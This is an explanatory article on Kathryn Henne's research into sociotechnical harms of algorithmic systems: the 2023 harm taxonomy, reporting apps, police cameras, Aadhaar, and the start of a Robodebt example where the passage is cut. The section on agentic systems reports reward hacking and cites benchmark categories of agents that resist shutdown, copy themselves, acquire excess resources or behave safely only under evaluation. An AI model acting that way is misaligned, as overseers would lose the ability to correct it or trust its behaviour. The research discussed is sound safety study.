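# Kathryn Henne on sociotechnical harms and the regulation of AI

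## Henne's career and the ideas behind her work on AI

Kathryn (Kate) Henne is a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra who studies how science and technology affect the way societies govern health, public safety and welfare. She directs the university's School of Regulation and Global Governance (RegNet) and leads the Justice and Technoscience Lab. Her work on artificial intelligence concerns algorithmic systems, meaning software that sorts, predicts, recommends or generates, considered together with the product and setting in which people use it. She and her co-authors treat the harm these systems do as the result of technology and society acting together, and they study data technologies as instruments of surveillance and control. Most of this research is collaborative, including a 2023 taxonomy of algorithmic harms that she wrote with ten others. She has also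 said publicly when she thinks rules for AI can work.

Henne came to AI from criminology. According to her ANU research profile, she has a doctorate in criminology, law and society from the University of California, Irvine, awarded in September 2011, with graduate certificates in feminist studies, critical theory and the anthropologies of medicine, science and technology. She already had master's degrees in social ecology and kinesiology, the study of human movement. She later held a Canada Research Chair, a government-funded professorship, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, and then became RegNet's director.

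Much of her research has little to do with computers. Her most recent book, *Violent Impacts* (2025), written with Matt Ventresca, is about why some people with brain injuries count as part of a "concussion crisis" while others stay at its margins. Other projects concern women's leadership in Australian sport and knee injuries in women and girls. She is also interested in who gets counted in her work on data, which includes a forthcoming book with Jenna Imad Harb on digital welfare states. ANU records prizes for her work from two computer science conferences, one on AI and ethics and one on human factors in computing. Henne told Benjamin Hosking, who profiled her for the university, that her interest in unequal impacts stems in part from growing up in a small Pennsylvania town, five hundred metres from one of the largest landfills in the United States.

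### The Justice and Technoscience Lab

Henne and her colleagues set up the lab in 2019. She told Hosking that they wanted to support students who worried about the unintended consequences and harms of emerging technologies, and that the group is "agnostic to the individual technology". Its subjects include AI, climate finance, digital public infrastructure and neurotechnologies. RegNet reported in 2021 that lab members studied during the pandemic how people adapted to changing rules.

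Because Henne's lab does not focus on a single technology, it can apply lessons from one field to another. A payment system and a brain implant have little engineering in common, but in both cases officials may approve a product for its intended use and only later discover how it affects people they had not considered. Henne's team looks for effects that policymakers did not anticipate, partly by studying the experiences of those affected. The drawback of this breadth is that the researchers depend on others for technical detail, and the lab works with scholars elsewhere at ANU and at other institutions.

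The lab's other task is to condense the large body of social science research on bias and discrimination in algorithms for engineers and policymakers, who often lack the training to use it. Henne says this allows them to improve the design of their systems. The 2023 taxonomy is one product of this work. Hosking's profile gives no example of an engineer who changed a design as a result, so it is better evidence of the lab's aims than of its results.

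### Humanising Machine Intelligence

Henne was also a chief investigator, one of the senior researchers responsible, on Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), a large ANU programme on AI and values. At its launch, ANU promised the programme more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years and said the aim was AI that represents and promotes "Australian values". The philosopher Seth Lazar, who led the project, said the phrase did not assume one agreed set of values, since Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through voting, public discussion and press scrutiny. He argued that the values engineers build into machines should have the same democratic backing.

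In a call for doctoral students, ANU (2020) gave a fuller picture. The team then had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, together with nine research fellows and three doctoral students. They planned to work in three stages: understand the risks and opportunities of existing systems, answer the underlying questions about values, then design both technologies and social structures to match. They divided the work into four themes:

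- the exercise of power through data and AI, by governments and by platforms
- personalisation, such as tailored news feeds, advertisements and prices
- the design of moral considerations into machines that act without supervision
- the interaction between people and AI systems.

The first theme is the nearest to Henne's own research. It covered, for example, whether automated decisions in government comply with existing public law.

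It is harder to establish whether HMI still exists. In April 2024, Henne's author profile at The Conversation listed her as a chief investigator, but her current ANU profile lists her on the executive of a different body, the ANU Integrated AI Network, and does not mention HMI. The project was active in 2023, when it had more than 40 members and a new director, the computer scientist Lexing Xie, according to UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), a notice for a talk that May. ANU reported that members held a workshop in December 2023 to celebrate their achievements since 2019 and discuss the future. By August 2024, ANU was describing members of Henne's lab as members of the Integrated AI Network, and it names Xie as that network's director.

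The funding history supports the same conclusion. ANU's *Strategic Research Initiatives Governance Framework* (2023) records that HMI was a runner-up in the university's 2018 Grand Challenges competition, which probably explains why UT Austin dates HMI to 2018 and ANU dates it to 2019. The winning teams received $10 million, while the runners-up received development money that the university's colleges then matched. The university ran no further competition after 2019 because of the financial effects of COVID. In the same document, its managers discussed how to wind down research initiatives gently and gave the example of converting an institute into a "virtual network" with less support, though they did not name HMI there. Most likely, HMI wound down as a separate project after 2023 and some of its people carried on in the network, but ANU does not appear to have announced a closure or a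 merger.

### What "sociotechnical" means

An outcome is sociotechnical when technical parts and social relations produce it together, so that neither alone explains it. In their 2020 prospectus, the HMI researchers used a thought experiment to argue that if designers built an AI system that was morally perfect in a vacuum, but ignored how people predictably react when they use such systems, they would end up with a very bad one.

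*Example: a wrong tax demand*

Suppose a tax office buys software that scores returns for likely evasion. A casual worker's income varies widely from month to month, and their return scores 87 out of 100. The officer handling it has two hundred cases to clear that day, sees the score but not the reasons for it, and sends a demand for payment. The worker owes nothing, but under the office's rules they must pay before they can appeal, and they cannot afford an accountant.

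An engineer might explain this failure in purely technical terms, saying that the model wrongly flags irregular income as concealed income because the developers trained it mostly on people with steady salaries, and that the remedy is better data. That may well be correct, and the office should fix the model. But every model makes errors, and the same office would handle the next one, about some other group, and issue the same kind of demand.

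A manager might instead blame the officer for not opening the file, and respond with a reprimand or a training course. This may also be correct, but most officers with two hundred cases would do much the same. The officer did not set the caseload or decide to display a bare score.

A sociotechnical account includes the model's error and the officer's haste, along with what connected them to the harm: the caseload, the display, the rule about paying first, and the worker's lack of money for help. The harm also depends on how the office uses the software. If the office used the same scores to decide whom to call with an offer of help, the same mistake would take a few minutes of the worker's time.

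Researchers disagree about how much belongs on the social side. The HMI prospectus focused on the cognitive habits, biases and moral failings of the person using the system, and one remedy it suggested was to show more clearly how uncertain a choice is. That would help the officer in the example, but it wouldn't change the rule that makes people pay before they appeal, which is a matter of who has power over whom. Henne's lab starts with questions of power. ANU describes the lab's purpose as understanding how "power asymmetries affect technoscience in practice", where technoscience means science and technology treated as a single activity.

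A critic could object, with some justification, that an account with so many causes lets everybody off. A sociotechnical description does not divide up the blame, so the vendor and the tax office could each use one to blame the other. The description is still useful in practice because somebody is in charge of each cause. The vendor controls the training data, the office controls the caseload and the screen, and whoever made the payment rule can change it. Deciding which change would prevent the most harm for the least money requires evidence from the case at hand.

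### Regulation in the broad sense

Scholars at RegNet use the word "regulation" in a broad sense associated with Christine Parker and with John Braithwaite, a professor at the school. It means any public or private practice that tries to steer behaviour, of which law is one kind. A smaller caseload or a clearer screen would therefore count as regulation. ANU accordingly describes the field as the study of how various actors, governments and institutions "shape the course of events in society".

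*Example: a news feed*

A social media company ranks the posts its users see. Publishers learn which headlines rank well and write more like them, so the company's formula steers what journalists produce, even though no parliament has voted on it. Other parties also steer the company. Advertisers can withdraw their money, app stores can set conditions for distribution, and consumer law forbids certain kinds of deception.

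Under this definition, people can regulate an algorithmic system and also use it to regulate others. The HMI researchers had both in mind when they named their first theme "Automating Governance/Governing Automation". The definition also lets Henne treat a welfare agency's use of data and a government's rules for AI as parts of one subject. Company policies, contracts, technical standards and older laws already steer the people who build and sell AI, so by this definition AI is regulated even before a legislature passes an AI law, although people often call it "unregulated" until then. People disagree about how well these existing forms of regulation work.

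So wide a definition has the drawback of putting an act of parliament in the same category as a ranking formula, even though people can vote out a government but not a platform's engineers. The HMI prospectus argued that power is just when those who hold it use it to do the right things, and legitimate when it is also suitably responsive to the will of the people subject to it. A feed that buried every false story might be just in this sense and still lack legitimacy, because its users had no say in what counts as false. The broad definition helps a researcher find where people are being steered, but it does not settle whether anyone had the right to steer them.

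People who see regulation only as a legal burden on business will naturally judge a rule by the cost of compliance. Henne is a co-author of RegValue 1.0, an evaluation tool that RegNet describes as measuring the value of regulation as well as its burden. Her RegNet colleague Veronica Taylor led the tool's design and pilot with the government of the Australian Capital Territory between 2023 and 2025.

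### Intersectionality

The tax office and the news feed both affect some people more than others, and Henne's training in feminist studies is relevant to how she describes those differences. Intersectionality is the view that inequalities such as race, gender and class combine and cannot be properly understood one at a time. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, writing about Black women whose discrimination claims courts had split into separate questions of race and sex.

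*Example: knee injuries*

Henne works with an Australian research centre that aims to prevent knee injuries in women and girls, who, according to RegNet, suffer more sports-related knee injuries than men and tend to have worse outcomes. She leads the centre's work on gender, particularly how it intersects with other inequities such as economic marginalisation. Comparing women with men gives an average for all women, which cannot show whether girls from families with little money face different problems from girls whose families can pay for surgery and months of physiotherapy. A programme designed around that average might suit only the girls whose families can pay.

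For software, the point is partly arithmetical. A system could have an error rate of 25% for poorer women and 5% for richer women, poorer men and richer men. If the four groups are the same size, an auditor who checks by gender will find an error rate of 15% for women and 5% for men, and an auditor who checks by income will find 15% for poorer people and 5% for richer people. Both results are correct but misleading, because only poorer women have a higher error rate, and neither audit shows that it is 25%.

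Dividing people into finer categories may leave some groups with too few people for a reliable error rate. Four characteristics with two values each, for example, make sixteen groups. A table of error rates also doesn't explain why poorer women fare worse. The reasons might include the jobs they hold, the records that agencies keep on them or the help they can get when something goes wrong. A researcher has to study how these women live and how institutions treat them to find out, which is one reason Henne's lab collects accounts of lived experience as well as reading the research on models.

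## The 2023 taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) sorted the harms that computing researchers had described into five categories, so that people who build software could look for them before release. They presented the paper that August at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Montreal. Henne is the third of its eleven authors. Eight listed Google as an affiliation, including the first author, Renee Shelby, who also listed Henne's lab at ANU. Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon listed only McGill University, and Henne listed only ANU. Henne has since disclosed research funding from Google in an article for The Conversation.

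### Classifying harm by who suffers it

The authors define harms from algorithmic systems as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They treat these harms as sociotechnical and count power in society among the causes. Under this definition, a flaw in a model that nobody uses is not yet a harm. A system can do harm while working as its designers intended. For example, one woman described in the literature kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage because she had no way to tell the app what had happened.

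Researchers had already published many lists of this kind, but Henne and her co-authors saw limits in each type. Lists for a single domain, such as social media or cyberbullying, do not transfer easily to software used in many settings. The same kind of object detector may run in a self-driving car, a surveillance camera and a tool for blind people. Lists for a single type of model suit a team that works on one language model, but a search engine or a content moderation service runs several models at once. Auditors often use lists of failures instead. Jack Bandy's list, for example, consists of discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Such lists help an auditor find out what went wrong in a system, but they are less useful for anticipating who or what it will harm.

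The 2023 taxonomy starts from the effects of algorithmic systems on individuals, communities and societies. Its authors kept the number of main categories small because they designed it for practitioners with minimal knowledge of harms.

### How the authors built it

The researchers used a scoping review, a structured search that maps what a literature says about a subject without measuring the size of any effect. In February 2022 they began searching an index of computing literature for eight phrases, including "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". The search produced 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They found another 125 items by following citations and searching the publications of professional bodies and non-governmental organisations. After excluding 38 that were off topic or unavailable in full, they had 172.

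Two researchers read the sources independently and recorded how each one defined or described harm. They created a new code for each new kind of harm and stopped looking for papers when further reading produced no new themes. The team then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the rest. They kept terms that computing researchers had already settled on, which gave them three of the five categories: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. They formed the other two, interpersonal and societal harms, from the remaining codes.

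The three established categories contain 14, 11 and 10 codes, while interpersonal harms contain 66 and societal harms 68. About four-fifths of the kinds of harm the team found are therefore in the two categories with the least agreed vocabulary, which are also, predictably, the vaguest.

Two of the eight search phrases were "allocative harm" and "representational harm". The authors had a fair reason for choosing them, because the terms had dominated the machine learning literature since 2017, but searching for a term tends to find papers that use it. The prominence of these categories in the results is therefore weak evidence that harms naturally divide that way. The authors finished extracting data in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the review's five stages was a trial with engineers, so we can't tell from the review whether teams that use the taxonomy find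 more problems than teams that don't.

### The five categories

The categories have twenty sub-types between them.

- Representational harms occur when a system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups. It may stereotype, demean, erase or alienate a group, deny people the chance to identify themselves, or treat social categories as fixed facts of nature. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people than for names associated with white people.
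- Allocative harms occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that have historically been marginalised. The sub-types are opportunity loss and economic loss. If advertisers target housing advertisements by race, for instance, some people see fewer homes they could rent or buy.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works less well for some groups than for others. The people affected may feel alienated, have to put in more work to get the same result, or lose the benefit of the product altogether.
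- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or between people and institutions, and often reduce a person's sense of control. They comprise loss of agency or control, technology-facilitated violence, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations. In one case a woman had left a controlling partner, who then began to appear where she was. When her car's air conditioning failed, customer support helped her discover that a second person was using the car's app.
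- Societal harms build up over many uses of many systems, and people often feel them only indirectly. They affect information, culture, politics and civic life, the economy, and the environment. The environmental sub-type runs from mining for materials, through the energy that computers consume, to electronic waste.

*Example: a recorded job interview*

An employer might ask job applicants to record their answers on video and use speech recognition to transcribe them. The usual measure of such software's accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Shelby and her co-authors cite research that found rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. At those rates, a 200-word answer would have about 70 errors for a Black applicant and 38 for a white one.

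So far this is a quality-of-service harm. An applicant who notices the problem may record the answer again in an accent not her own, which is increased labour, and may reasonably feel that the product was not built for people like her. If the employer then ranks applicants by their transcripts and she misses the shortlist, the harm becomes allocative, because she has lost the chance of a job. The authors mention job application videos as a setting where poor service can lead to allocative harm. If many employers buy the same product, the effect on employment could be large enough to count as societal. Errors in a court transcript would go under political and civic harms, even if the software were the same.

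The vendor can reduce the error rate, and the employer can read the answers properly or accept them in writing. The vendor's change would eliminate the applicant's extra work, and either party's change might keep her from losing the opportunity.

The rates date from 2020, so they are weak evidence of how a product sold today would perform. An employer would have to test the current version on people who speak like its applicants.

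### Sorting harms in practice

The job interview fits several categories, as the researchers expected. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed, and they encourage users to consider the different ways a harm may play out instead of isolating one. This is sensible advice for finding problems, but it is less helpful for counting them, because a single bad transcript could be recorded as one harm or as three.

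Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri met this difficulty in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (2025), when they applied the taxonomy to research on disabled people. They started with 423 publications, kept 76 from 2019 to 2023, and found 175 instances of harm. They first gave each scenario every label that seemed to fit, then went back and either chose a "root" harm or split the scenario into separate ones. They also merged increased labour with loss of service because they judged that, for disabled users, the two differ mainly in severity.

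Some labels were still applied inconsistently. Wang and colleagues put the difficulty that people with sensory disabilities have in checking a system's output under quality of service in their introduction, but under interpersonal harm in their results. They and Shelby and colleagues also quote the same complaint, from a person frustrated by apps that recognise only two genders, but Shelby's team uses it to illustrate a system denying someone the chance to identify themselves, while Wang's uses it to illustrate the erasure of a group. Both readings are reasonable. But one person did the labelling for the disability review, and the three authors deliberately did not seek agreement on the labels, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have chosen the same ones. Two companies using the taxonomy to compare products could easily arrive at different tallies.

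The review is more convincing as a map. It describes 48 patterns of harm in 22 sub-categories, where the 2024 manuscript of the same review had 24. Three of the patterns were new:

- People with sensory disabilities may be unable to check what a system tells them. A blind person who uses an app to describe a photograph has to trust the description.
- Institutions may rush or force the adoption of assistive technology. An organisation could, for example, replace human interpreters with cheap sign language software, which looks like access but leaves Deaf people worse off.
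- Systems may lend authority to the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a defect in the person and ignores the lack of support around them.

A test of the software alone could easily miss the second of these, since much of the harm comes from the loss of the interpreter. On speech recognition, the review also reports that punctuation errors in captions hinder deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than spelling mistakes do. The word error rate does not reflect this, so a vendor could lower it and still not give these viewers what they need.

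Wang and colleagues found no direct example of environmental harm in the papers they reviewed, although they expect the climate harms of AI to fall disproportionately on disabled people. They had selected venues that focus on users' experience, and users rarely encounter a data centre's emissions. For the same reason, they warn against reading their totals, such as 61 interpersonal harms and about 10% allocative ones, as measures of how common each harm is. Still, they might not have noticed that environmental harm was missing from the papers if the taxonomy had no heading for it.

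### What the list leaves out

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy mostly reflects academic research, which aligns mainly with Eurocentric worldviews. They do not cite community groups that campaign about algorithmic systems, though they think a survey of those groups' work would be valuable. In an earlier draft, they added that most of their sources were in English and might not resonate globally. The taxonomy could therefore omit a harm that people in rural Indonesia know well if researchers have not written about it.

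The authors also describe a paradox in which a taxonomy helps a team think beyond its members' own experience but can divert attention from harms it doesn't list. A reviewer may stop looking after checking every item. The authors recommend that users keep their "critical imagination", but this is hard to require. A company could make it more concrete by asking people outside the team to describe harms in their own words before it consults the taxonomy.

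The draft also warned against using the taxonomy to quantify a system's overall harm. This is good advice because the categories overlap, so they can't simply be added up, and a simple count would give a wrongful arrest the same weight as an irritating voice assistant. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much worse the arrest is, because the taxonomy doesn't assign weights.

In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Charley Johnson (2023), who writes about technology and power, objects to minimising harms one at a time. He compares it to whac-a-mole, where each mole goes down and later comes back up. He published the essay seven months before the conference and does not mention the taxonomy, but his argument is relevant to any project of harm reduction.

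His main case is a remote proctoring tool that the University of Southern California used to watch students for signs of cheating. A task force confirmed that the tool made more errors with dark-skinned students than with light-skinned ones. The communications scholar Mike Ananny, who was asked to join the task force, located the error in the data and models, but also in the assumption that every student has a quiet room, in lecturers who might accept the tool's flags without question, and in a university that had long relied on large classes with as little labour as possible. Johnson concludes that such errors are public problems and need collective action, because no single company or institution can solve them.

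The taxonomy would only partly handle this case. A reviewer could record worse service for dark-skinned students, and an allocative harm if someone lost a degree because of a false flag, but would have no label that pointed to class sizes. Still, a university can stop using a proctoring tool this week, while changing how teaching is funded might take a decade, and students will sit exams in the meantime. Shelby and colleagues also write that technical fixes alone cannot remedy these harms and that social and cultural change is necessary. They and Johnson differ mostly over where to begin, and a list of harms is a reasonable start if the people who use it also ask why the same harms keep recurring.

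### Autonomous agents and loss of control

Most systems in the 2023 taxonomy classify, rank, recommend or generate something, and a person or institution then acts on the result. An AI agent takes the actions itself, often in many steps and with little supervision. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper on this subject. It cites an early version of the taxonomy, and Rismani is a co-author of both papers.

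Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification means that people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it. Directness of impact means that the system acts on the world with no human in between, and goal-directedness means that it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective. The fourth characteristic is long-term planning. In a literature review, for example, a search engine leaves the user to choose and read the papers, while a more agentic system does the whole review given only the topic. Chan and colleagues insist that none of this moves moral responsibility from people to machines.

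They expect several kinds of harm, and these fit the taxonomy unevenly:

- Delayed, systemic harms fit well. The authors cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have raised housing costs across the United States, which would be a societal harm of the economic kind.
- Collective disempowerment fits less well. It happens when people hand over so many decisions that a community no longer governs itself, or when power collects among those who build the systems. The taxonomy has a sub-type called "loss of agency or control", but its examples are personal, such as an app that shows a grieving worker a photograph of her dead mother. The political and civic sub-type is closer, because it includes people losing political power.
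- Some harms are not yet known, and the authors look for their possible sources in the behaviour of machines. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. In a boat-racing video game, a system learned to circle endlessly for points without finishing the race.

The boat hurt nobody, and the taxonomy defines harm as lived experience, so reward hacking is hard to classify until the same behaviour occurs in a bank or a hospital and somebody suffers from it. That delay is tolerable for many products, because the first harms are small and the company can correct them. But waiting until someone is harmed could be a serious mistake if the agent resists correction.

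Researchers who study AI agents have since made categories for the agents' own behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes a category for autonomy and control, which covers agents that copy themselves, acquire resources beyond their intended scope, resist shutdown, or behave safely under evaluation while pursuing other aims in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates risks that an AI system drives by its own decisions, risks that it enables by making a harmful user more capable, and sociotechnical risks that arise from interactions among people, institutions and technical components. The 2023 taxonomy covers enabled risks, such as stalking through a car app, and sociotechnical risks well, but it covers risks driven by an AI system's own decisions much less well.

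"Loss of control" has no settled definition either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found too little consensus for policymakers to act on. The definitions differ partly on whether the machine has to do anything dramatic. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a passive form, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The tax officer with two hundred cases to clear has already lost control in this sense, even though the software did not resist.

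The approach of Henne and her co-authors has most to contribute on this passive form, because its causes include caseloads, screens and incentives as well as code. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes close to their view without starting from their taxonomy. It treats human control as a matter of degree and focuses on what people can no longer do, whereas most of the discussion focuses on what an AI system can do. Agents can reduce human control without gaining any themselves, for instance by accidentally shutting down cloud services that communications depend on. A company that wants to release an agent today would need to test how it responds when someone tries to stop it. The company could then use the taxonomy to identify who would be harmed if nobody tried to stop the agent.

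## Data technologies in policing, violence prevention and government

Technology-facilitated violence is one of the interpersonal harms in the 2023 taxonomy. In 2021, Henne published two articles with Renee Shelby and Jenna Imad Harb about apps and chatbots that help people report sexual violence and harassment. The researchers concluded that tools meant to protect people can also monitor, sort or exclude them. Henne has made related arguments about police cameras, identity systems and welfare, and she co-authored a 2025 study of generative AI in Australian government.

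### Apps for reporting sexual violence

The market for these apps grew after 2010. The Obama administration held a competition called Apps Against Abuse in 2011, and interest rose again in 2017, when the #MeToo movement drew attention to how often institutions had failed people who reported harassment or assault. *Whiteness in and through data protection* (Shelby, Harb and Henne, 2021) surveys a range of these tools, including chatbots that offer emergency assistance and education. *The Datafication of #MeToo*, by Henne, Shelby and Harb, examines two products closely.

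An American non-profit runs Callisto for people at universities. A survivor fills in a standard form and identifies the perpetrator by, for example, a phone number or social media account. An algorithm then checks whether anyone else has named the same person, and a legal counsellor can advise on what to do next. Spot is a commercial chatbot for workplaces. It interviews employees about harassment or discrimination, using techniques that its co-founder compared to police interviewing, and sends a report to the employer's human resources staff.

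Both products depend on datafication, or turning conduct or experience into data that people can store, analyse and act on. A survivor's memory of an assault becomes a record that a computer can compare with others or a manager can view on a dashboard. The apps also collect data about the act of reporting, such as the survivor's browser and device, the pages she visits and how long she stays on each.

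The researchers argue that survivors produce all this data but have little control over it. Callisto's privacy policy allowed it to keep some or all of a user's data after she closed her account. When The New Yorker asked the founder, Jessica Ladd, whether Callisto would retain reports from people who had left, she replied, "Don't tell anybody, but yes". Keeping the reports is sensible because a second victim may name the same person years later. But the policy gave this matching priority over the wishes of a survivor who may want her entry deleted so she can put the matter behind her.

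Both organisations relied on users' consent to their terms. But if an employer makes Spot the official way to report harassment, an employee has to accept those terms or give up the official channel. In *Feminist data protection*, the introduction to the journal issue that included *Whiteness in and through data protection*, Theilen, Baur and colleagues argue more generally that focusing on consent can hide the power imbalance between those who give it and those who ask for it.

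The evidence on the two apps is limited. The researchers reviewed 273 articles and 15 videos, along with privacy policies, advertisements and financial reports, and tried the apps themselves where possible. Spot is sold only to organisations, so they relied on the company's videos. They could not inspect the algorithms, and they did not interview survivors for the study. A privacy policy sets out what a company may do with data, which is not always what it does. The harm from sharing data also depends on what is shared. Callisto encrypted survivors' accounts so that its staff could not read them without permission, while Google Analytics received information about visits to the site. Sharing that information still intrudes on someone who wants nobody to know she was there, but much less than passing on her account of a rape would.

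### Whiteness and racial capitalism

The researchers use "whiteness" to mean a social hierarchy in which white people's experience is treated as everyone's and so goes unmentioned, not the skin colour or beliefs of individuals. They point out that for much of its history American law did not protect women of colour from sexual violence, and that people are still more likely to blame victims of colour for their own assaults. The designers of an app that treats all reports alike may therefore have unintentionally built it for the users whom institutions are most likely to believe.

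Spot's form had optional fields for gender and occupation but none for race, and its makers presented the bot as "completely unbiased" because it was not human. Henne, Shelby and Harb argue that leaving race out does not make a report neutral, because people write and read it in workplaces that are not neutral.

The researchers criticise the apps both for collecting too much data and for failing to record race, and it is hard to fix one problem without worsening the other. Recording race would give a company more sensitive information about people who may already distrust it, but without that information the company could not tell whether managers dismissed more complaints from Black women. One compromise would be to make the question about race voluntary and store the answers separately from the reports, using them only to check how the employer treats different groups.

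Racial capitalism is the view that racism and capitalism sustain each other, so that racial inequality is part of how organisations make money. The researchers apply this view to the companies behind the apps, which claim ownership of data that survivors supply, use the data to improve their products and attract customers, and use images of diversity as marketing. Callisto's website carried drawings of people with features stereotypically associated with Black and Brown people, but the researchers found nothing in the app's design that addressed the greater violence these groups face.

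The first two practices are common among online services and affect white users as well, so by themselves they are weak evidence about race. The researchers argue that people of colour experience more gender-based violence, so a business built on reports of abuse takes more from them while mostly white institutions benefit. This is plausible, but they do not break down either app's users by race. The marketing is more direct evidence, because anyone can compare the pictures with the product.

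Henne, Shelby and Harb want these systems to put the needs and rights of historically excluded users at the centre. They also warn that anonymising data is not enough, because powerful organisations can still exchange and profit from it. Theilen and colleagues summarise the other article as a call to dismantle whiteness as the normal lens for processing personal data. Both recommendations are too broad for an engineer to build from directly, but one who accepted the argument might start by removing outside analytics, letting users delete their entries, and paying survivors to test the design, choosing them from the groups that institutions most often disbelieve.

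### The case for the apps

Many people turn to these tools because other institutions have already failed them. A survivor who expects the police to doubt her may still want a dated record, since gaps in a later account can weaken a prosecution. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes two apps for this purpose. MediCapt records forensic evidence in a form that courts accept and sends it securely to police, lawyers and judges, while VictimsVoice helps people in unhealthy relationships in the United States document what they need to get protection. Unlike a paper form, Callisto can also connect two people who have never met but were harmed by the same person. A survivor who knows all about the analytics could still reasonably decide to use Callisto.

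Henne and her co-authors accept part of this. Shelby, Harb and Henne write that the technologies "both confront and constitute forms of oppression". The article on Callisto and Spot acknowledges that apps may put survivors in a better position to report, but argues that they do so on exploitative terms and that there was no public evidence of institutions acting effectively on the reports. The organisations' own figures concerned disclosure. Callisto stated that survivors were six times more likely to report after visiting its site, but people who seek out a reporting site are probably already thinking about reporting. The apps also do not protect anyone from retaliation. According to research the article cites, 35.8% of women who filed harassment charges in the United States also reported retaliation.

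This reply shows that the benefit is unproven, not that survivors would be better off without the apps. Settling that would require comparing people who reported through an app with similar people who went straight to their employer or the police, to see whether anyone acted on the reports and whether the complainants kept their jobs. A company could change many of the practices the researchers object to, such as sharing data with marketing firms, without giving up the matching.

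### Police cameras and the limits of trials

Police departments in the United States and Canada rapidly adopted body-worn cameras after reports of violence against people of colour, promising greater accountability. In *Body-worn cameras, police violence and the politics of evidence*, Henne, Shore and Harb argue that research evaluating the cameras favours randomised controlled trials, which assign cameras by chance and compare the results, and has thereby narrowed the problem of police violence to what happens in encounters between officers and citizens. They call this "ontological gerrymandering", a term from the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch for drawing the boundaries of a problem so that some assumptions escape scrutiny.

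A trial of police body cameras might count how often officers use force on shifts with and without them. It would not normally show why officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, or whether police later use the footage against the people filmed. In *Body cams alone not enough to prevent police violence* (2021), a university press release, Henne called the evidence on cameras "mixed" and said that evaluators were not consulting the most affected communities in the way they had asked for. She wanted broader reforms, including response teams without police and more money for housing, mental health and after-school programmes. She also said that Amanda Porter's research on Indigenous community patrols in New South Wales showed that such patrols can keep people safe and prevent contact between young people and the police.

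A narrow trial can still be a good way to answer a narrow question. If cameras prevented one injury in ten, that would matter a great deal to the people who would otherwise have been hurt. Footage can also help hold an officer to account afterwards, and Henne noted that body-camera evidence featured in the trial of Derek Chauvin for the murder of George Floyd. The community programmes she prefers need evaluation too. Her criticism is strongest against a government that buys cameras, cites a favourable trial and considers the problem of police violence solved.

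Henne and Matt Ventresca ask a similar question about public health in *Violent Impacts*, their 2025 book on brain injury. According to ANU, the book traces how law, science and social inequities shape people's understanding of these injuries. Researchers' choices about what to count can affect who gets help. For example, if they studied concussion mainly in professional athletes, their data would reveal little about people whose partners had injured them at home. A health department relying on that data might pay for doctors at sports grounds but not for screening in women's refuges.

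### Aadhaar and digital welfare

Welfare agencies, like reporting apps, require data before they offer help, but on a far larger scale. Henne has written about Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The government launched it in 2009 as a voluntary way to get benefits to the right people. Many poor people had no identity papers, and by one estimate only 27% of welfare money reached the correct recipients. Aadhaar came to cover more than a billion people. After a change of government in 2014, people needed the number for various public services and many private financial transactions.

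Henne argues that Aadhaar requires people to disclose information about themselves to get services without requiring the state to be equally open to them. The state also acquires only isolated facts about people, such as a fingerprint that can confirm a woman's identity but not whether she has enough to eat. The first person to receive an Aadhaar number, a woman in rural Maharashtra, reportedly said later that it was worth little if the benefits it secured could not end hunger.

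Supporters reply that reliable identification reduces inequality by helping poor people get what they are owed, and the World Bank put the possible savings at up to US$11 billion a year. A government can save money by no longer paying impostors or by no longer paying eligible people who failed a check, and the total does not separate the two. In March 2014 the system was authenticating about 300,000 identities a day. If 1% of those checks had wrongly failed, 3,000 people a day would have had trouble proving who they were. A well-off person might find this annoying, but someone waiting for rations could go hungry. Any government that uses such a system therefore needs to offer another way to prove identity and give staff the authority to accept it.

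Tech Policy Press reports that the Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia are using Aadhaar as a model. It also reports that private companies, including the facial authentication firm HyperVerge, have a role in India's system.

Henne and Harb discuss the wider subject in *Digital Welfare States*, which ANU lists as forthcoming from Oxford University Press. In earlier work, Henne drew on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's idea of a "digital poorhouse", in which linked databases keep information about poor people even after their circumstances change. A single missed appointment or a mistake in a file may continue to make someone look like a risk to every agency that consults the record.

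### Robodebt

Australia's best-known failure of this kind is Robodebt, an automated scheme that the federal government began in 2015 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures did not match, the person had to prove the average wrong or face a debt.

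*Example: a year of uneven work*

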